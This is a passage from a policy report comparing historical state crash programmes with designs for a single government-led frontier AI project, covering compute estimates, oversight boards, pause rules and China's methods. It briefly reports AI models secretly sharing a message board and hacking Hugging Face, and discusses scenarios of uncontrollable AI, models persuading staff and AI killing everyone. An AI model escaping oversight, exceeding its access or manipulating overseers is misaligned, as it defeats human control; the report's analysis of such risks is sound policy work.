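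That summer Roosevelt asked the Rubber Survey Committee, led by Bernard Baruch, who had headed the War Industries Board in 1918, to sort out the quarrels over methods and materials. The committee warned that the programme could not succeed on time without a firm claim on construction materials, and its report led to the appointment of a Rubber Director. The Director gets too much of the credit, because the first 250,000 tons of annual capacity to come into production all predated the Baruch report, as Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* noted.

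By the end of the war, 87 per cent of the rubber Americans used was synthetic, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*. American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* calls the programme an industrial policy triumph. But the economist Alexander Field, in an article quoted in Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026), writes that the United States "never escaped the threat of running out" during the war, and that the shortage reduced both military power and factory productivity. The two judgements are compatible, since building the plants was a remarkable feat but would have been far less urgent with a larger stockpile or an earlier start.

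The programme was also poorly suited to invention. The government made the companies share their patents, and Streb, who compared the American and German programmes, found that firms responded by withholding their more advanced discoveries. He also found that I.G. Farben, the German producer, improved its efficiency more under fixed prices than the American firms did under contracts that covered their costs. According to the Library of Congress's *Technical Reports and Standards*, Solo (1958) was harsher in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the Senate, where he portrayed the programme as a wasteful tug of war between oil companies and officials without technical knowledge.

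### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

President Kennedy asked Congress for a moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space. NASA managed the Apollo programme, and contractors built most of the hardware. The programme cost $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 prices, and took more than twice as long as the Manhattan Project.

In 1962 NASA chose one way of reaching the moon, using a small lander that would separate from the main craft in lunar orbit, and designed everything around that choice, whereas Groves had kept several routes going to the end. It shared his impatience with testing, and flew the Saturn V rocket with all its stages live on the first launch instead of trying them one by one. Schedule pressure contributed to a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969.

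Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, was much quicker. The Trump administration announced it in May 2020 and put it under the health and defence departments. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, took charge of the science and General Gustave Perna of logistics. They backed vaccines based on three technologies and paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. If a vaccine failed its trial, the government would throw its doses away. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December, seven months after the announcement.

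The programme depended on years of earlier research. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and Moderna gave its first trial dose two months before the programme began. Pfizer took no government money for development, though it had a $1.95 billion order for doses. Backing several vaccines proved useful, because Sanofi's produced a weak response in older people and had to be reformulated. The programme had aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021 but delivered well under 100 million.

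### Programmes that fell short

Germany, where chemists had discovered fission, started its nuclear research before the United States did. Army Ordnance took over the work in September 1939. By early 1942 it had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, so it handed most of the research back to civilian bodies. German physicists wrongly ruled out ordinary graphite for slowing neutrons in a reactor, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which saboteurs and bombers attacked in 1943. They never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

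Wellerstein argues that Germany's failure to reach the industrial stage mattered more than whether its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, fully understood chain reactions. The decision against building factories was not obviously foolish, because Germany would have had to build something like the Tennessee plants within range of Allied bombers, with labour and materials that its armies needed immediately.

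Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer parallel to AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 to build computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. The ministry set up a central institute in Tokyo, and the country's main electronics firms lent it researchers. The project focused on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and on special machines with many processors to run it.

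After ten years and about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million, the institute had working parallel computers and a generation of trained researchers, but few people wanted the machines. Ordinary commercial processors had improved so fast that the special hardware offered little advantage, and logic programming had not produced the promised abilities. Later progress came mostly from neural networks, which learn from data. American alarm about the project helped produce DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which was similarly premature.

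### The programmes compared

The cost shares for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from Stine, and the others are rough estimates based on total spending.

| Programme | Science at the start | In charge | Role of private firms | Peak yearly cost (per cent of the economy) | Approval to result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Sound theory, no reactor or separation plant | US Army | Built and ran the plants | 0.4 | 37 months | Two types of bomb |
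| Synthetic rubber | Process known and in use in Germany | Rubber Reserve Company, later with a Rubber Director | Built and ran government plants | About 0.2 | About 2 years | Most American rubber by 1945, after a severe shortage |
| Apollo | Rockets flying, none large enough | NASA | Built most of the hardware | 0.4 | 98 months | Six landings |
| Operation Warp Speed | Vaccine designs ready, first trials under way | Health and defence departments | Developed and made the vaccines | About 0.1 | 7 months | Two vaccines in 2020, doses late |
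| German nuclear effort | Fission known, some reactor physics wrong | Army Ordnance, later civilian bodies | Supplied uranium and heavy water | Under 0.01 | No result in over 5 years | No working reactor |
| Fifth Generation | No proven route to machine reasoning | Trade ministry | Lent researchers, built prototypes | Under 0.01 | Main goals unmet after 10 years | Parallel computers with few users |
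| Strategic Computing | No proven route to machine intelligence | DARPA | Worked under contract beside universities | Under 0.01 | Main goal unmet after 10 years | Some useful military software |

Among the successful programmes, speed depended more on how much science remained to be done than on spending. Warp Speed began with vaccines already in trials and took months, while Apollo had to develop most of its equipment and took eight years at the same peak cost as the atomic bomb project. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and the failed programmes were also by far the cheapest. More money would probably have helped the German physicists, but probably not the Fifth Generation project, because it was building the wrong kind of computer.

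### Would the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

Everyone involved in the fast programmes could recognise success, because a bomb either explodes or fails to, and infections in a vaccine trial can be counted. Without such a clear target, officials cannot tell whether a programme is on course. A clear target does not guarantee success, however. The Soviet Union also aimed for the moon, and it lost all four of the giant rockets it launched for the purpose.

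AGI has no agreed test, but a government could set a measurable goal instead, such as a training run of a certain size. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that a national project could complete a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing behind GPT-4. Officials would know when the run had finished, but not whether the result was worth the money or whether they could control it. Nobody has a test of control equivalent to the 1945 bomb test. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list control among the hardest problems for an American national project, and ask how such a project would recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous. They think the attempt would carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe and favour an international halt.

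The science is more favourable to a crash programme now than it was in 1982. Laboratories already sell AI models, which they have improved for years by adding computing power and data. Neither DARPA nor the Japanese institute had anything comparable. But Levin and Maas also consider the possibility that AGI depends on one last theoretical breakthrough that takes few resources to apply once somebody has it. In that case, a huge engineering effort would gain little, and a small team might reach AGI first.

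The bomb and the moon landing were also simpler because the government was the only customer. Groves did not need to find buyers for plutonium. Stine contrasts this with American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when researchers had to produce technology that private buyers wanted. The government created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large plants that industry thought too risky. The corporation closed in 1986, after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support.

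Frontier AI has millions of paying customers, so the laboratories have an alternative to state funding. Private spending on AI is already a larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project was at its peak. A government that spent on the wartime scale would therefore be one large buyer among several, unless it used its legal powers to displace the others. It could instead copy Operation Warp Speed, in which the government bought the first vaccine doses and left the companies free to sell vaccines commercially later. But vaccine makers wanted a guaranteed buyer because their product was risky, and AI laboratories have less need of one.

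Competing laboratories already run parallel efforts, and a merger could reduce their number. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American computing power would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, and would bring progress in scale forward by about a year. Groves managed rival methods under one command, and a merged project could in principle do the same, provided it did not put every chip into one enormous training run. The laboratories also use broadly similar methods, so having several teams train similar models may protect less against failure than the three uranium plants did. Streb's finding about rubber patents is a further warning, because companies that expect to compete again after the emergency have a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves.

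A merged project could not speed up every step by adding chips. Berg and Ho point out that a laboratory has to run a series of smaller experiments before it risks a much larger model, and that these take time however much hardware it has. Groves could skip the pilot plants because he could clean a magnet coil and start again, but a failed training run might waste months of the country's computing power, and skipping safety tests on a powerful model could do irreparable damage.

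Existing industrial skill is the condition that AI meets most easily, but the firms that have this skill have much more to lose than DuPont did. DuPont could lend its engineers to the atomic bomb project and then return to making chemicals, and the patents it gave up were in a business it did not want. An AI laboratory would be handing over its main product, and its investors would expect far more than the one-dollar fee DuPont accepted. The war also made it awkward for DuPont to refuse in 1942, while a forecast about AGI may not put the same pressure on a laboratory.

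The Manhattan Project may be the wrong wartime model if officials cannot agree on a goal. Gross and Sampat (2022) argue that people who invoke it often overlook Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran dozens of other programmes. The office signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities for work on radar, penicillin, the proximity fuse and other projects, and most of the researchers stayed with their existing employers. A government could use the same approach to fund better security at AI laboratories or tools that repair software flaws, since it can at least check whether these work.

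## Designs for a single government-led AI project

Most plans for a government-led AI project follow the model of Leslie Groves rather than Vannevar Bush, putting the leading researchers, the chips and the final decisions under one authority. That authority would have to bring these together from companies that now compete with each other, and the main published designs differ on how it would do so.

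Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, expects the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 month-by-month scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the government instead builds up the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the main companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether a project should exist and asks how one could avoid a catastrophe.

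| | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 | Belfield | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | Laboratories merge around a few hundred core researchers | Rival projects join OpenBrain in one of two endings | Companies and allied governments become partners | Government controls development directly |
| Chips | A new cluster costing about a trillion dollars | Rivals' data centres go to OpenBrain | The partnership gets the newest chips first | Possibly a monopoly on the chips needed for frontier training |
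| Site | A secure location | Company data centres with military security staff | A cluster in the United States under American guard | Data centres with no outside connection |
| Command | Officials confirmed by the Senate | The president and OpenBrain's leaders | The US government, after consulting its partners | An expert board that can stop training |
| Release | Companies develop civilian uses after the initial danger | OpenBrain sells a weaker model and keeps the best | The project or licensed firms give members access | The board rules on training and internal use |

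### Merging the teams and pooling the chips

Aschenbrenner says little about how the merger would work, and admits that almost no one has figured out how to organise it. He wants the Senate to confirm the senior officials, because in the 1940s even the vice president did not know about the atomic bomb. He would also start the project a couple of years before the crisis, to leave time to improve security and build "a functioning merged lab". *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) still counts his forecast of a project by 2027 or 2028 as open, because national security agencies have become more involved but have not launched one.

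In AI 2027, consolidation begins with computing power. By August 2027 AI is speeding up OpenBrain's research 25-fold, and its Chinese rival is two months behind. The White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. The act no longer allows such requisitions. Officials could partly achieve this by giving OpenBrain's orders for cloud time priority ratings, but the other companies would keep their machines and charge OpenBrain to use them.

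Belfield would leave the companies in private hands and shift the chips to the partnership gradually. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot, and then build a larger cluster every year or two if the results were good. Later, governments would have manufacturers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else. Other companies could buy those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Governments would not need to ban private frontier training by law, because companies outside the partnership would lack the hardware for it.

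His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads it, allied governments share the cost, and the size of their contributions affects how much technology they receive and how soon. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Allies would have some bargaining power in an AI partnership because they make most of the hardware, and they might supply a project of their own if the American government shut them out. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects work on sharing a project among governments, most of it from a line of research the institute does not plan to continue.

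One of Belfield's main arguments, that governments might have to share the cost of a cluster, has weakened since 2024. He thought then that building a cluster for hundreds of billions of dollars would risk the survival of even the largest firms. Anthropic alone has since disclosed $417 billion of future leases. The need for memory chips is now a better reason to include allies than the need for money. His schedule also suits a government that can wait, because a pilot followed by two larger clusters could take three to six years.

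Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. A government that expected AGI within two years would probably care most about security and feasibility, where the allied project does worst.

### Secure sites and the people inside them

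RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has defined five levels of protection for model weights. The third should stop most criminal groups and dishonest employees, and the fourth and fifth are meant to resist determined states. No company had reached the third level when Belfield wrote.

At the upper levels, investigators would ask researchers about their finances, relationships and drug use, and staff would need permission to attend conferences abroad. They would work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones or the usual office software. A company cannot easily impose all this by itself, partly because American law stops it from rejecting non-citizens unless the government requires it to. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make recruitment harder.

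In AI 2027, the Pentagon gives OpenBrain's staff two months to get security clearances. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect politics and those who sympathise with AI safety, whom it sees as potential whistleblowers. A spy still remains after the purge. The company can manage without the staff it loses because AI already does most of the research. Losing such staff would harm a real project much more if it started before research was automated. The project would also lose some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

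Aschenbrenner argues that only the government has a chain of command fit for such a powerful technology. He says that courts, laws and officers' duty to refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas the special boards that AI laboratories created for themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". His argument supports public authority over the project but does not settle who inside the project could halt a training run, or on what evidence.

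### Rules for training, pausing and release

Hastings-Woodhouse answers that question in the most detail. Her project has a civilian board of technical experts, to which Congress gives binding powers. The nearest existing model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party, but can only make recommendations. The AGI board would need a supermajority to let a model past each of four checkpoints:

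1. before its main training begins;
2. after that training, before developers refine the model;
3. before staff use it inside the project, for example to speed up research;
4. before it receives more data, computing power or access to other systems.

At each checkpoint the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. Nuclear regulators similarly ask reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

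Any technical employee could also stop a training run between checkpoints by contacting one designated senior colleague, who would keep away from the model so that it could not talk them out of acting. The employee would have to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk analysts, perhaps within an hour. If the auditors and analysts found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official a few hours later. The president could order a halt through the same colleague. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the employees' power to the cord that any worker in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the line. Because a saboteur could abuse this power, she offers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause.

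She also separates people whose interests might distort their judgement. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and others would decide what to do about it. Intelligence analysts who track China would work apart from the developers, because developers might welcome exaggerated reports of Chinese progress as a reason to go faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that they had worked less cautiously because of mistaken fears about German and Soviet progress.

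Most of these rules apply before any public release, because a model could be stolen or escape control while only the project's staff are using it. The board would limit how much AI could speed up the research, since a 30-fold acceleration might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. Belfield discusses release to outsiders in more detail. Users could access the model through the project's own servers, or the project could send the weights to licensed firms in each member country, much as a central plant supplies enriched uranium to power stations. Sending out the weights would give members more independence, but the weights could then be stolen from any of the licensed firms as well as from the project.

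The pause rule depends on somebody noticing the danger. OpenAI did not discover that its models had been sharing a message board until the models had hacked Hugging Face, so a right to stop training would not have helped its staff before then. The checkpoints do not rely on such luck, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, in which case her rules would delay AGI. A government that had founded the project to beat China would be under heavy pressure to relax them.

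### How AI 2027's dates have held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group estimated that at the slower pace this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later shortened the group's forecasts slightly.

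The table compares some of the scenario's predictions with what happened. The 2025 results are the AI Futures Project's own. Fortune reported the figure for OpenAI's 2026 revenue in December.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best model scores 85 per cent on a standard software test, SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
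| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | The best American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| China starts to merge its AI developers | Mid-2026 | Its main developers still competed in late 2026 |
| Leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion | End of 2026 | OpenAI earned about $50 billion, and Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion |
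| A company keeps a model from the public because of its hacking ability | January 2027 | Anthropic had restricted Mythos by mid-2026 |
| The White House considers nationalising the leader but waits | February 2027 | Date not yet reached |

FutureSearch's forecasters had thought the scenario too fast. A year after it was published, FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The economic predictions have done well, but the political ones are harder to judge because most of the government's actions in the scenario fall in 2027. The scenario correctly predicted that the military would buy more AI in 2026, but did not foresee that the Pentagon would exclude a leading developer from its systems.

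For anyone planning a consolidation, the most important error in *AI 2027* is the large gap it predicted between the leading company and the rest. In the scenario, OpenBrain is so far ahead that it is the obvious firm to receive everyone else's chips. A real president would have to choose among several companies that are almost level, and the losers could plausibly complain of favouritism. A joint venture would avoid having to choose a winner, but its managers would still have to decide whose methods and model to build on.

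The scenario AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the United States combines its leading AI projects, outside researchers join the safety work, and the merged team switches to AI whose reasoning people can read. The team then builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. In the other, the race continues and AI kills everyone. The scenario therefore treats consolidation as a way to gain time for safety work, not as a safeguard in itself.

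### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest the US government has come to starting a national AI project, but it is far from any of these designs. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025 told the department to build a shared platform for AI in science, linking the national laboratories' supercomputers with government research data and automated laboratories. Scientists are meant to use it to train specialised models and run AI agents on problems in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The order gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem.

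In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. These companies supply tools and expertise but keep their own staff, chips and models. The order gives the department no authority over what they train or release, and does not set AGI as a goal. Any large expansion would need money from Congress.

The hardware is small by industry standards. Solstice, the largest AI machine the department had announced by then, was to contain 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s. Berg and Ho estimated that a national AGI project could have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, more than a hundred times as many.

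The Genesis Mission could still be useful to a later project. The Energy Department already runs secure sites, employs people with clearances and has experience managing contractors. Its agreements also give officials a working relationship with most of the companies they would need. But the Mission would have to gain control of frontier training before it became the kind of national project discussed here.

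### How much computing power could a project assemble?

Berg and Ho reached their figure in July 2025 by asking what the spending of an earlier crash programme would buy today. The Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would be worth about $122 billion a year. They chose the larger figure of $244 billion, which is 0.8 per cent of GDP. This was the share that went to NASA as a whole at the height of the Apollo programme, about twice the share of Apollo alone. Their calculation for three years of spending was:

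0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3<sup>2</sup>) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × (100 × 86,400) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations

The first term is based on the assumption that 80 per cent of the money goes on hardware. In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second, and this improves by 30 per cent a year, so three years of purchases provide 3.99 times as much computing power as the first year's alone. The project then uses all the chips for 100 days of 86,400 seconds each. The 0.4 accounts for real training runs achieving only about 40 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed. The final 2 accounts for less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform twice as fast.

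Berg and Ho checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales to American buyers. They arrived at 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. With the efficiency assumptions from their first method, the same number of chips would perform about 1.9 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, close to their overall estimate of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>.

A run of that size would be about 500 times larger than the biggest one known in July 2025. If private laboratories kept increasing their largest runs fourfold a year, they would reach that size in mid-2029, about four and a half years after early 2025. A project that finished by the end of 2027 would therefore be about a year and a half ahead of them, somewhat less than the two years that Berg and Ho give.

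The electricity estimate is less convincing. Berg and Ho put the requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, and thought that the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants due in 2027 could cover it. But their assumptions produce 7.4 gigawatts only if a chip running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed also draws 40 per cent of its full power. A busy chip usually draws much closer to full power, so the requirement could be as high as 18 gigawatts. Epoch AI's January 2026 figures also imply a higher requirement, of more than 10 gigawatts for about 15 million H100-equivalents, before server and building overheads. A project on that scale would probably have to spread its training over several sites.

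### The same comparison in December 2026

Private buyers now spend more on hardware than the $195 billion a year that Berg and Ho's project would have spent. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If 72 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre equipment goes to the United States, matching the country's share of AI compute since 2022, American buyers are spending about $310 billion a year on it at that quarter's rate.

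The number of chips has grown just as fast. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. If that total grew 2.5-fold in line with chip sales, it would reach about 37 million by the end of the year, with about 27 million in the United States. Berg and Ho expected the United States to reach 27 million a year later, but they counted only Nvidia's chips, while the newer figure includes other makes.

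| | Berg and Ho, July 2025 | Rough equivalent, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on hardware | $195 billion by the state | $310 billion by American buyers, on Nvidia equipment alone |
| American H100-equivalents | 27 million at the end of 2027 | 27 million at the end of 2026 |
| Largest possible 100-day run | About 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations | About 1.9 × 10<sup>29</sup>, if the project used every chip |
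| Extra chips from one year of state spending | Most of the project's supply | About 7 million H100-equivalents, if manufacturers could supply them |

State money would therefore add much less than it seemed to in 2025. An Apollo-sized budget might buy 7 million H100-equivalents in 2027, while American buyers would add about 40 million that year if growth continued. Nvidia cannot fill its existing orders, so in the short run a government with $195 billion would mainly outbid private customers for chips that would be made anyway. It could increase supply by guaranteeing orders for new factories, but these would take years to build.

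Almost all the gain would now come from pooling. Berg and Ho equated the four- to fivefold increase from pooling with about a year of progress, but growth may have slowed since. If the largest training runs now grow only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, a single laboratory would need 18 to 21 months to achieve the same increase.

No government could pool every chip, though. The chips are spread across many data centres, often without the fast links that a single training run needs, and they serve paying customers. A project that took half of them for 100 days could complete a run of at most about 9 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. That is more than 200 times the largest run known in July 2025, but taking so many chips would disrupt much of the AI industry.

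A single enormous training run may not be the best use of the chips. The AI Futures Project guessed in early 2026 that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Companies had found other uses for their chips. In AI 2027, OpenBrain decides against new giant training runs in June 2027 and devotes a quarter of its computing power to small experiments. A real project would probably also divide its chips between training, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and pooling chips would help with all three.

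### One project or several?

Security is the strongest argument for a single project. Such a project would have fewer networks to defend than several companies, and could work more closely with American intelligence agencies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that the project's model weights would probably be harder to steal. But they would be a more valuable target, so rivals would try harder to steal them, and perhaps sooner. A very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect, and could be more exposed than the separate laboratories it replaced.

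Aschenbrenner thinks security is almost enough by itself to justify a project. Security does justify government help, but it justifies merging the laboratories only if the government cannot protect several at once. The government could set a strict security standard for all of them and lend them the people and technology to meet it, and the companies would have a strong reason to comply because they have so much revenue at stake.

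A merger would also end the commercial race between American laboratories, in which a company that stops for safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. Having fewer projects would also reduce the chances of catastrophe if any frontier project might produce an AI that nobody can control and one such AI is enough to cause it. Regulation could achieve some of these benefits by making every laboratory pass the same tests. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Forethought therefore expects a merger to reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much.

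Merging the American laboratories could ease or intensify the race with China. A larger American lead would let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage, but China might respond by speeding up. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause. Either way, the merger would not end the race. The AI Futures Project has since recommended a different approach in *AI 2040*, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that this plan depends on joint regulation with China, because the US government has no control over the situation while the race continues.

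Merging AI companies into one project would speed up development only if pooling their resources saved more time than reorganising them took. Researchers would have to move, obtain clearances and agree on common software, and a large public project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies it absorbed. These delays would come at the start, whereas the extra computing power would help only once the merged team could use it. If the reorganisation took a year, the project could lose much of the 18 to 21 months it was supposed to gain. A government that expected superintelligence within a year would do better to leave the teams where they are and redirect chips to them.

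Several competing projects are better than a single one at finding mistakes. If one laboratory relies on a flawed safety test, a competitor has the expertise and the motive to expose it. Hastings-Woodhouse's board, auditors and dissent channels are meant to recreate this inside one organisation, but all of them would depend on the same government for their appointments and budgets. A single project can also pursue rival methods, as Groves did with uranium enrichment, but he could judge them by how much uranium they produced. A flawed method of controlling AI might appear to work until it was too late to correct it.

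Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. It stresses its uncertainty and says that no one should be very confident in favour of centralising. At the end of 2026, its case looks somewhat stronger because no American company is far enough ahead to be the natural centre of a merger, but weaker because pooling may now gain more time than Berg and Ho estimated.

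A government could secure several laboratories first and merge them later if it had to. Waiting is risky, because a merger during a crisis would bring together people who had never worked under the same rules, possibly after a rival had stolen their best ideas. But an early merger would be hard to undo. A single project could promise to sell access widely and submit to outside checks, but Forethought points out that these promises would be policies that the project's leaders could withdraw without losing customers to a competitor.

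## China's methods of state direction and the reaction of rivals

The Chinese government already has the authority over its companies that an American president would largely have to create to set up a single AI project. Yet at the end of 2026 it had not merged China's leading laboratories or taken one over. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize a private firm because it has so many ways of steering one.

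### Steering without ownership

Chinese officials usually begin with a published plan. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and provinces to spread AI through the economy. OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* reproduces this guidance, known as "AI Plus". Ministries then write more detailed plans. Eight agencies, led by the industry ministry (MIIT) and including the one that supervises state-owned companies, issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Companies can learn from these documents which products are likely to attract public money.

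Observers disagree about how closely Chinese organisations follow the state's plans. OODA Loop expects state-owned companies, investors and universities to act in unison. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, reject the common view of a top-down system that leaves everyone else little room to act.

Much of the public money reaches AI companies through government guidance funds, which invest state capital in favoured industries. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, state investors have led some of the sector's largest financing rounds. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the ownership of the five leading start-ups through company filings in August 2026.

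| Company | Founders' position | State holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6 per cent of the Chinese company | 0.28 per cent, through a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | 51.8 per cent of the Chinese company | 18.1 per cent, spread over 18 government bodies |
| StepFun | Not clear since an April 2026 restructuring | Shanghai state funds, shares not yet known |
| MiniMax | 22.7 per cent of shares, but control through extra votes | None listed |
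| Zhipu | 30.2 per cent, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9 per cent, plus 3.5 per cent held by Tsinghua University |

The size of a state holding is a poor guide to the control it gives. None of the 18 government bodies appears on Moonshot's own share register, because each invested through a fund or partnership. DeepSeek's state investor owns far less but reportedly has the only outside voting shares, because the commercial investors accepted non-voting units, which they agreed not to sell for five years. Its 0.28 per cent holding is too small to outvote the founder and may matter more as a sign of official backing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite it.

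Beijing can also attach special rights to a tiny shareholding. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. The American government's golden share in U.S. Steel similarly carries a veto. Communist Party rules also require a party cell in any firm with at least three party members. A cell rarely runs the business, but it gives officials a regular contact inside the firm. Few of the industry's leaders seem to belong to the party. WireScreen counted seven members among 52 prominent figures, and only one of the seven was a chief executive.

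State-owned companies are important customers, and their supervisor has pressed them to invest more in computing. Local governments also give start-ups vouchers to rent computing power. The national plan for 2026 to 2030, in a translation published by WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce, adds a nationwide computing network with a platform to monitor and schedule its use. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees this as a response to American export controls, which have forced China to get more out of the hardware it has. The platform could become an allocation board for compute, although a network of scattered data centres is better suited to everyday use of models than to a single huge training run.

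China also has the authority over model releases that Washington had to improvise for Fable 5. Since 2023 companies have had to register generative AI services with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. American Affairs contrasts this with the United States, which hesitates to regulate models but puts many legal obstacles in the way of building data centres. Chinese leaders want both speed and obedience. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that in a January 2026 speech Xi Jinping compared AI to the steam engine and electricity and warned that it must not "spiral out of control".

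### Two Bombs, One Satellite

Chinese leaders often invoke Two Bombs, One Satellite to inspire national technology efforts. That programme gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970, along with the missiles to carry them.

Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955. The Soviet Union trained Chinese scientists and supplied much of the equipment for enriching uranium, then withdrew its advisers in 1960, during a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In 1961 Chinese leaders argued over whether the country could afford to continue the programme, and decided to continue. In November 1962 they put the work under a commission led by the premier, Zhou Enlai, with seven vice-premiers and seven ministers as members. The commission could order any ministry or province to supply what the programme lacked, an authority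 over competing departments similar to the one Roosevelt gave James Byrnes in 1943. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, four years after the Soviet advisers left.

The programme relied on a small group of scientists, several of whom had studied or worked abroad. American officials kept the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen under restrictions for five years because they suspected him of communism, then let him leave in 1955. He then led China's missile work. The Chinese state later endangered its own experts during the Cultural Revolution, a political campaign that began in 1966. A mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, one of the programme's leading materials specialists.

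### The "new whole-nation system" and chips

The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* reports that Xi has said AI development must make full use of a "new national system", also translated as "whole-nation system". In chips, the situation closely resembles that of the 1960s, because a foreign power has cut off a vital technology and Beijing has responded by concentrating money and talent on replacing it under central direction. In its five-year plan, Beijing promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields including integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software.

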